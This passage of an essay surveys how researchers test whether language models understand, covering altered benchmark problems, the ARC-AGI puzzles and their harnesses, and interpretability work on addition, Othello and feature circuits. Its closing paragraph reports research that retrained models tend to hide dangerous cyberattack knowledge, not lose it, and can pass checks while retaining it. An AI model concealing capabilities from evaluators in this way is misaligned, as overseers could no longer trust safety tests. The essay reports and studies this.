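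The same two models did much worse in a broader test. Each model wrote new questions about a concept it had handled correctly, answered them, added some deliberately wrong answers, and graded all the answers. o3-mini's grades disagreed with what it had intended 33% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 25% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on potemkins, since a model can also agree with its own mistakes. They are better described as a lower bound on errors, because a disagreement can also come from an arithmetic slip or from a deliberately wrong answer that happens to be right.

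Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with the leading models of late 2026. A related experiment suggests that stronger models could fail for a different reason. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions and checked whether models noticed. Every model missed 69 of them, and 62 of those had structural changes, such as a missing phrase. One falsified definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, omitting the words "in a primary element". The models' wide background knowledge let them fill in the gap without noticing it. An experienced engineer might well do the same, so this failure can come from knowing a subject well.

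### Altered versions of known problems

A model can memorise the solution to a famous problem as easily as it can memorise a definition. Changing the problem slightly should expose the memorisation, because the memorised answer will then be wrong.

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2024. They turned each of 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection into a template whose names and numbers can vary, as *LPDS* (2026) describes. A template might read, "*Name* bakes *x* trays of *y* rolls and sells *z* of them. How many are left?" The answer is always *xy* − *z*, which is 15 for 4 trays of 6 rolls with 9 sold. A model that understands the problem should do equally well with other numbers.

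Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that accuracy fell consistently on the new versions. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In another version, they added a clause that did not affect the correct answer, such as a remark that three of the trays were new. According to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

Adding irrelevant clauses always gave stronger evidence than changing the numbers, and the evidence from changed numbers has since weakened. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open-weight models, using a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others, and only 8 showed a significant change. When a model gets about 80 of 100 questions right, chance alone can easily move its total by three or four.

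Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's group had said otherwise. The difference is moderate, in that the share of numbers below any given size differs by at most 12 percentage points between the two sets. Even so, it could affect scores, because a model might see that it has to multiply trays by rolls and still get 47 × 68 wrong. Among the models whose scores did change, some had trouble with arithmetic, while others lost track of which quantity was which. Only losing track of the quantities suggests that a model hadn't understood the question.

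Superficial changes to a problem have little effect on stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests that applied seven kinds of alteration, in increasing amounts, to the same 100 problems. The performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, broke down when the problem came with a lot of extra context. The stronger models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were largely unaffected by changes of format and wording, and both are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

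Results on harder problems are similar. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Closed models from the leading companies mostly kept their accuracy, while two open-weight models lost about half of theirs. The exception among the closed models was Claude 4.6 Opus, whose accuracy fell by 52%. Its responses to the altered problems were mostly refusals, so its score was a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

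Models have more trouble when a problem looks familiar but needs a different kind of solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a test that pairs riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. For example, the answer to "What has hands but can't clap?" is "a clock". A matched question might be "What has hands and can clap?", and the sensible answer is "a person". All nine models were less accurate on these matched questions than on the riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to literal reasoning, but each of the others kept looking for a clever answer on more than a third of the literal questions.

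The most informative result is that the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the literal twin. With each step up the researchers' memorisation scale, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the riddle and fell by 24% on its twin. A model that would otherwise get each right half the time would, one step up, get the riddle right 59% of the time and the twin 43% of the time. Harder literal questions alone would not explain why accuracy on them fell as memorisation of the riddles rose, so the models were retrieving answers at least some of the time.

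Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, think that the choice between memorisation and reasoning is too crude for newer models, which may instead recognise the type of problem and apply the usual method. They tested models on puzzles about what people know about what others know. Changing the story hurt the models' performance much less than earlier work had suggested, but the models still struggled when people in the puzzle had different access to information, so that the usual pattern no longer applied.

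A classic puzzle of this type shows why that is hard. Ana and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks each whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each can reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have known the first time.

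In a variant of the puzzle, Ben wears a blindfold, and both children know it. Ana learns nothing from his first "I don't know", since he couldn't see her. But Ben learns from her "I don't know" that she saw mud on him, because otherwise she would have known that she was the muddy one. So Ben works out that he is muddy, but Ana never works out that she is. A model that had learned the pattern "two muddy children both know on the second round" would get this wrong, even if it could solve the original puzzle with any names or setting.

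Blindfolding Ben turns the puzzle into one of Grimm's counterfactual questions. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also answered open-ended questions about the consequences of imagined changes, and all of them scored well below full marks. They did better on scientific and technical questions, where the consequences follow from stable mechanisms. Low scores in other areas are harder to interpret. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a historical event had gone differently, so the score depends partly on what the test's designers think would have happened. The muddy children puzzle is a cleaner test because the new answer can be proved.

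### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that test takers couldn't prepare for a particular puzzle. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, has its own rule. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The rules draw only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In the Foundation's tests, people took an average of about 30 seconds per puzzle on the first version and 300 seconds on the second.

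ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a collection of 135 small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do, and even what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each level as

score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

with a cap to limit the effect of very efficient play. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%. The testers stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, so finishing a level at all is worth roughly 4%, and later levels count for more than early ones.

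Scores on all three versions rose from very low to nearly perfect. The last column gives the scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

| Version | Early result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at release, March 2026) | 100% |

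These scores are higher than most people's. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of the first version of ARC-AGI, in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

The games also record every action, which helps show how a model succeeded. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory. Its theory was that clicking teleported the active character, and the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to push things and match shapes. Opus kept its theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered. The first level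 alone would have suggested that it understood the game.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs to simulate a game, and in one case a program to compare its predictions with what happened. These notes look much more like a world model than Opus's theory did, because they contain rules that apply beyond the current level and that the model can test. Written notes don't prove how a model chose its moves, but a player with a false theory is unlikely to beat most people at every stage of an unfamiliar game.

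Practice could explain some of the improvement. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones, so that few puzzles on the test are unfamiliar to it. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green. ARC puzzles use 3 for green, but the prompt did not include that mapping.

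The third version may have the same problem. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 30.2% on it, up from a previous record of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model was developed after the format had become public. Guanghan Ning tested it on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, much as Koretz gave schoolchildren a second test they had not been prepared for. Opus 5 improved there too, but by far less. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one odd game might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 at some ARC-AGI-3 games. His reply is fair, and both facts fit a model that improved in general, but most at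 what it had practised.

A system can also do well on the ARC puzzles without being able to do anything else. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters, which solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Another winning entry, CompressARC, solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 without pretraining, by looking for the shortest description of each puzzle separately. CompressARC's result supports the link between compression and finding a rule, but it also shows that a system can get a respectable score without understanding a wider subject.

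Testing conditions can affect scores as much as the model does. A model plays the games through a harness, the software that shows it the grid and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the alternative, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher scores are more fairly compared with theirs.

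Some of the early failures are therefore weaker evidence about comprehension than they seemed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what they had seen, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13% to 95%, although the 95% counts the better of two attempts on games that went badly. The model's parameters hadn't changed. Like the people who solved the tumour problem only after a hint, it had an ability that it didn't use unless prompted.

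A harness built around some games doesn't always help with others. Researchers built one around three of the games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a game outside those three but stayed at 0% on another.

These results can't show what prediction alone produces, because the leading models have also been through reinforcement learning, which rewards the kind of exploration and planning that the games require. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, base language models, which don't reason at length or adapt while they work on a puzzle, still did poorly on the 2019 version. The near-perfect scores are evidence about the whole training process, including whatever practice the developers chose.

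### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. Unsolved problems became a practical test in 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. Faisal also lists OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

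Proofs are better evidence of comprehension than final answers, because two errors in a calculation can cancel out and leave the right number, while a proof with two errors is wrong. Blind search can't explain a correct proof, because there are far too many possible proofs to try, just as there are too many conversations for Block's machine to store. Something has to guide the search towards promising steps, and knowing which steps are promising is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics. Experts had also tried the standard methods on these problems for years, so a familiar routine was unlikely to solve them.

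It is less clear how far the skill had to transfer, because a new theorem may still be a familiar kind of task for a model that has practised on a vast number of mathematical problems. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field. The paper contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says does not depend on domain knowledge. That contrast is too sharp, since experiments on transfer since Thorndike and Woodworth have mostly found that people's skills depend heavily on the setting in which they learned them.

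A company can have its system pursue thousands of ideas and publish the one that works. The failures rarely make the news, so nobody outside the company knows the success rate. A proof found this way is no less correct, but one solved problem is weak evidence about how reliably the system would handle the next one.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the conjecture and then scored 7.8% on simple games. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that the test settings exaggerated how poorly its mathematical ability carried over to the games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team now thinks the proofs and the games draw on the same abilities, namely finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. If so, the proofs are evidence of robust competence at a certain kind of work. They are also strong evidence that the models understand the mathematics involved, because the models had to work out how its parts depend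 on one another before anyone had written it down. But the proofs are not much evidence that the same models understand a sick patient or a legal dispute, where nobody can check the reasoning mechanically.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require finding new ideas as well as applying known ones. It doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, because the games in ARC-AGI-3, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

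### Learning during the test

In Schwartz and Martin's experiment, the students who had tried to invent a statistical measure did better than other students only when the test contained something to learn from. Researchers can easily test a language model the same way by putting new material in the prompt. The inductive bias probe also examines what a network does with new examples, but it changes the network's parameters through fine-tuning. Putting the material in the prompt leaves the parameters fixed, just as a student's schooling is fixed on the day of an exam.

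Researchers can test comprehension by giving a model a grammar book for a language that barely appears in its training text, such as Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in New Guinea, and asking it to translate. To succeed, the model must find and combine the relevant rules, often in sentences unlike any in the book. Success is still ambiguous evidence of comprehension, because the model might copy patterns from the book's example sentences and ignore the explanations. Repeating the test with either the examples or the explanations removed would show which the model relies on.

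Linguistics olympiads use a shorter version of the task. Contestants see a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and have to work out the grammar. Take an invented language:

- *sula bem* means "the dog sleeps";
- *sulati bem* means "the dogs sleep";
- *koru bem* means "the bird sleeps".

From these sentences, "the birds sleep" should be *koruti bem*. Without the second sentence, nothing shows how the language forms a plural, so a solver who still answers *koruti bem* must have got the ending from somewhere else.

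*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tests three leading models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, with some of the examples removed. The models gave some answers that they couldn't have derived from the remaining examples. They may have memorised the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-known languages, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, a correct answer to the original puzzle doesn't prove that a model learned the grammar from the examples. The researchers suggest writing new puzzles in extinct languages, which would at least rule out memorised solutions.

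A model can sometimes answer reading comprehension questions from memory. If it reads an article about Marie Curie and then says she was born in Warsaw, it may have known that already. Researchers therefore replace real people and places with invented ones. Models usually do worse on the invented versions, but in many earlier tests the rewriting also changed the sentences or the steps needed to reach the answer, so the invented versions may have been harder for that reason. *MemoReason* (2026) kept the task the same and changed only how familiar the names were, which made it possible to count how often a wrong answer about the invented person was the right answer about the real one. For example, if the article now says that an invented chemist was born in Oslo and the model answers "Warsaw", it is answering from its memory of Curie.

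A tester should also measure how much a model gains from the material. Suppose one model translates 20 of 100 sentences correctly without the grammar book and 70 with it, while another goes from 60 to 75. The second model has the higher final score, but the first learned more from the book, which helped it with 50 of the 80 sentences it couldn't translate beforehand. The book helped the second model with only 15 of 40.

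ARC-AGI-3 is also a test of this kind, because players start each game knowing nothing about it and must learn from their own moves. The number of actions a model takes measures how much experience it needs to learn, which is close to what Bransford and Schwartz meant by preparation for future learning. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median person. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something unfamiliar quickly, but it is unclear how unfamiliar the games were after training on similar ones.

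| Test | Criterion addressed | Main confound | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a concept, then use it | Explaining, and applying to new cases | No comparison with people, and disputable marking | The model can use the definition on the cases tried | The good definition was weak evidence of understanding |
| Judge its own examples | Errors that form a pattern | Slips that have nothing to do with the concept | The model's idea of the concept is consistent, though it may be wrong | The model has no single stable idea of the concept, or made a slip |
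| Solve an altered problem | Applying to new cases, and counterfactual questions if the change affects the reasoning | The new version may be harder, or the model may refuse to answer | The model didn't just repeat the old answer | Recall, if it gives the old answer; otherwise the cause is open |
| Solve unfamiliar puzzles or games | Applying to new cases | Training on similar puzzles, and harnesses that discard the model's reasoning | The model can find simple hidden rules from limited evidence | Little, until testers have tried other harnesses |
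| Solve an open problem | Applying to new cases | Heavy practice in the field, many attempts and unreported failures | The model didn't memorise the answer, and can find its way through a hard subject | Almost nothing, since experts failed too |
| Learn from new material in the prompt | Preparation for future learning | The model may already know the material | The model learned from the material, if it fails without it | The model didn't use the material, or needed facts that the material left out |

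## What the inside of a model can show

Anyone who looked inside the stored multiplication table and the multiplying system could easily tell them apart, because one contains 100 products and the other contains a procedure. A neural network, by contrast, contains only a long list of unlabeled parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a network performs by studying its parameters and internal activity. Their clearest results come from small networks doing tasks that the researchers fully understand.

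### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

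The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as a table of stored answers would. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

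Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. On a single circle, the method goes like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, about 175.2°, and 71 becomes about 226.2°.
2. Add the angles. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it uses the rule cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*, and a similar rule for the sine. The result is 401.4°, which points the same way as 41.4°.
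3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the result. The number 13 is also at 41.4°, so the gap is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

But 14 is only 3.2° further round the circle and would score 0.998, almost the same as 13. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 14 gets about −2.

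The researchers tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons, or small units, in one of its layers with values from formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the circles lowered it by 70%. We wouldn't expect a store of memorised pairs to depend on five particular frequencies.

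The held-out pairs had already shown that the finished network wasn't a lookup table, but looking inside revealed more about the middle of training. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the test pairs, so a tester would have seen a memoriser the whole time. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them, and found that it was steadily building the circle method and relying less on memory. Two copies saved at different points in that period would have had nearly the same scores, even though they worked quite differently inside. Scores on new pairs jumped only later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

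The training loss can't explain the change of method, because memorising had already brought it close to zero. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty that grows with the squares of the parameters. Memorising each pair takes some extra weight, while the circles use the same parameters for every pair, so switching to the circles lowers the penalty without raising the loss. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or a similar penalty it never did. When the researchers supplied enough training pairs, the delay before it generalised disappeared.

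The researchers did not reward the network for finding a principle, but they chose a penalty that discouraged memorising. Other choices also affect what a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circular features emerge with a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values determine which parts of a network succeed.

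### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, a player who places a disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are but not their current colours, which a player needs to work out which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the moves of 20 million random games of Othello. It was given neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening left out of its training data. To test whether it represented the board internally, the researchers trained probes to predict from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got more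 than 20% of squares wrong, while more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong.

A serious objection to this kind of evidence is that the probe might be working out the board itself. Anyone who knows the rules can do this from the list of moves, so a flexible enough probe might do it using any network that merely preserved the moves. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a jet stream in a climate model, which an analyst can find in the numbers although no variable in the model stands for it. One safeguard is to try the same probes on an untrained network. The probes got about 26% of squares wrong there, so training had clearly added something.

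Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, provided a better safeguard by showing that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs by player rather than by colour. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc on D3 counts as "mine" when black is about to move and as "yours" one turn later. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe is too simple to work out the rules of Othello, so the network must have done most of the computation.

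Even so, the network might never use this information. To rule this out, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes with it. Li and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Give the network part of a game and use the probe to read the board.
2. Choose one square and alter the internal activity until the probe reports a different colour there.
3. Let the network finish its calculation.
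4. Compare its predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicts and each legal move it misses as an error.

Without the edit, the network's predictions fitted the original board, so they averaged 2.68 errors. The edit reduced the average to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is hard to explain if the network works by recalling games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding the "mine" or "yours" pattern for the square to the network's activity.

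Li and colleagues also trained a second network on human championship games. They edited one square at a time to find out which squares affected each network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, they included squares far from the move, as one would expect if strategy mattered too.

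Interventions also have limits. Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit in several successive layers, because later layers draw on information that the first edit hasn't touched and partly undo it. After a single edit, they might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board. A successful edit shows that the representation affects the output, but other mechanisms may affect it too. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that it uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still worked in those late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

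Some findings still lack this check. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the patterns for the 64 squares and found them laid out much like the board, with neighbouring squares next to each other. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network relies on this layout, and that Li's team had seen a weaker, more jumbled version of it even in an untrained network.

### How the network works out the board

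Reading an accurate board from a network doesn't show how the network produced it. A person would start from the opening position and update the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that this network can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

Later work found many local rules instead. In one example Beckmann and Queloz cite, the network updates certain squares when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The same pattern elsewhere on the board needs a separate rule. Such a rule can be wrong, for instance when one of the neighbours already belongs to the other player. Later layers correct the mistake. Other units, called clock neurons, respond to how far the game has gone and favour moves that are usually legal at that stage, such as moves to the edge.

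By Wilkenfeld's standard, understanding is deeper when a short representation yields a lot of information, so the network's local rules amount to a shallower understanding of Othello than that of a player who knows the one rule about trapping discs. But the network's design prevents it from applying that rule in the most obvious way, and nobody has shown that a much tidier method would fit into eight layers. The local rules also produce a representation of the board that the network then uses, so they are more than a list of associations between moves.

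In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the board representation isn't peculiar to one network. However, Rofin and colleagues found that networks represent squares less well when those squares have no bearing on the next move, and that this gap grows in deeper layers. Such a gap helps to explain the confusion between boards that Vafa's group found.

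### One skull, two networks

Obvious alternatives to the Othello and addition networks, such as networks that had memorised games or sums, would behave differently on new cases. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture that is a complete record of what the network does.

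The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly changing the networks behind them. Nobody set a target, and over many generations one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network of the same design, starting from random parameters, in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

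Each neuron's activity at every pixel can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right sides of these pictures matched from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's pictures were a patchwork, and their two sides didn't match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one parameter at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one parameter opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every parameter they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others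 that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this structure, possibly in large models too.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly when viewed in the right way, since its neurons might each mix several tidy features that different axes would separate. They tried other axes and also moved many parameters together in random directions. The trained network's skull image still fell apart, and the bred network's still changed in sensible ways.

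A bigger problem is that the two networks had very different histories. The bred network came from many generations of pictures, each of which had to appeal to somebody after random changes. That process favours networks in which a small change produces another good picture. The trained network learned from only one skull, and nothing in its data showed how skulls vary or that a mouth can open. A language model's training data, by contrast, contains the same idea in a huge number of contexts. The experiment proves that networks can behave identically and have very different structures, but it gives only weak evidence about which structure large models have.

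Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, released in 2020, for signs of fracture in language models. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9, but in all three trials it said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10. Newer models rarely make such mistakes. The researchers reply that the fracture might remain inside a model that no longer shows it, as it does inside the network that draws the perfect skull. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires other evidence.

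They suggest the difference should appear when a model learns. If a model does arithmetic in one place for calculus and in another for physics, teaching it a better method in calculus won't help its physics. Training changes a model's parameters, so the experiment with single parameters gives some idea of what further training would start from. On this view, two systems that give the same answers can differ in how well they learn something new, as Bransford and Schwartz found with students.

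### Three tiers, and several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of the same thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | The board inside the Othello network |
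| Principled | Many separate facts, through one rule that produces them | The circles in the modular addition network |

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one that became active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or when the model was shown a picture of it. The feature was strongest only when the bridge was present. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but the test doesn't measure how much the feature matters in an ordinary conversation, because ten times the maximum is far outside normal conditions.

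For the second tier, Beckmann and Queloz also describe how a model stores fixed facts. In certain layers, activity in the Golden Gate Bridge feature triggers a feature for being in San Francisco. The Othello network goes further by updating its record of the board after every move.

The third tier is the most demanding, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It compresses thousands of sums into one method, the method rests on true facts about angles, and it works for sums the network has never seen. But the network's understanding is very narrow. It can't explain an answer or describe what would change if the clock had 12 hours instead of 113, so it would fail Grimm's test. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallised, because it is fixed once training ends. They contrast it with fluid understanding,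 the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem. They cited the ARC puzzles as a weakness of language models, though leading models have since all but solved them.

A large model can answer a single question using mechanisms from every tier, along with memorised text and crude shortcuts. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute that it ends in 5, or in 95. Together they give 95. A person would probably carry a digit instead, but Claude is still calculating the answer rather than looking it up.

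Combining mechanisms can also cause errors. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the form of a logical argument correctly, and others that respond to whether its statements are plausible and can override the first. Given "all apples are edible fruits" and "all edible fruits are fruits", a model readily accepts that all apples are fruits, but it is less likely to accept an equally valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions.

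Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good behaviour across many cases can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. Even when researchers find a principle inside the model, something else may have produced a particular answer. Asking which mechanisms produced that answer is therefore more useful than asking whether the model as a whole understands.

Researchers can sometimes separate the mechanisms a model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. Jack Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to different parts of a model raised its average loss over many texts. Changing parts the model uses on many inputs raises the loss much more than changing parts it uses on only a few. Removing the parts used on only a few inputs made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical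 reasoning.

### How far the methods reach in large models

Researchers have applied these methods well beyond toy networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. They found that it represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. Anthropic's researchers have traced mechanisms in Claude models for planning a poem and for suggesting a diagnosis. They also found a mechanism that uses rotation, much as the addition network does, to detect when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length.

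These accounts cover particular tasks, and often particular prompts. A full account of a large model requires a list of its parts, and researchers disagree about what the parts are. The usual theory, called superposition, is that a model has more features than neurons and stores them in overlapping patterns, so each neuron is involved in many unrelated features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of features at a time. Beckmann and Queloz note that the features the autoencoder finds can be artefacts of the method.

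Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But recognising what a neuron responds to is only a first step, since researchers could also do this for most of the neurons that make up the Othello network's local rules.

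Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to study a practical case of two systems that behave alike. Developers sometimes retrain a model to forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then check that it gets questions on the subject wrong. A model that withholds the knowledge could get the same score as one that has lost it. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been retrained to forget by several methods, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

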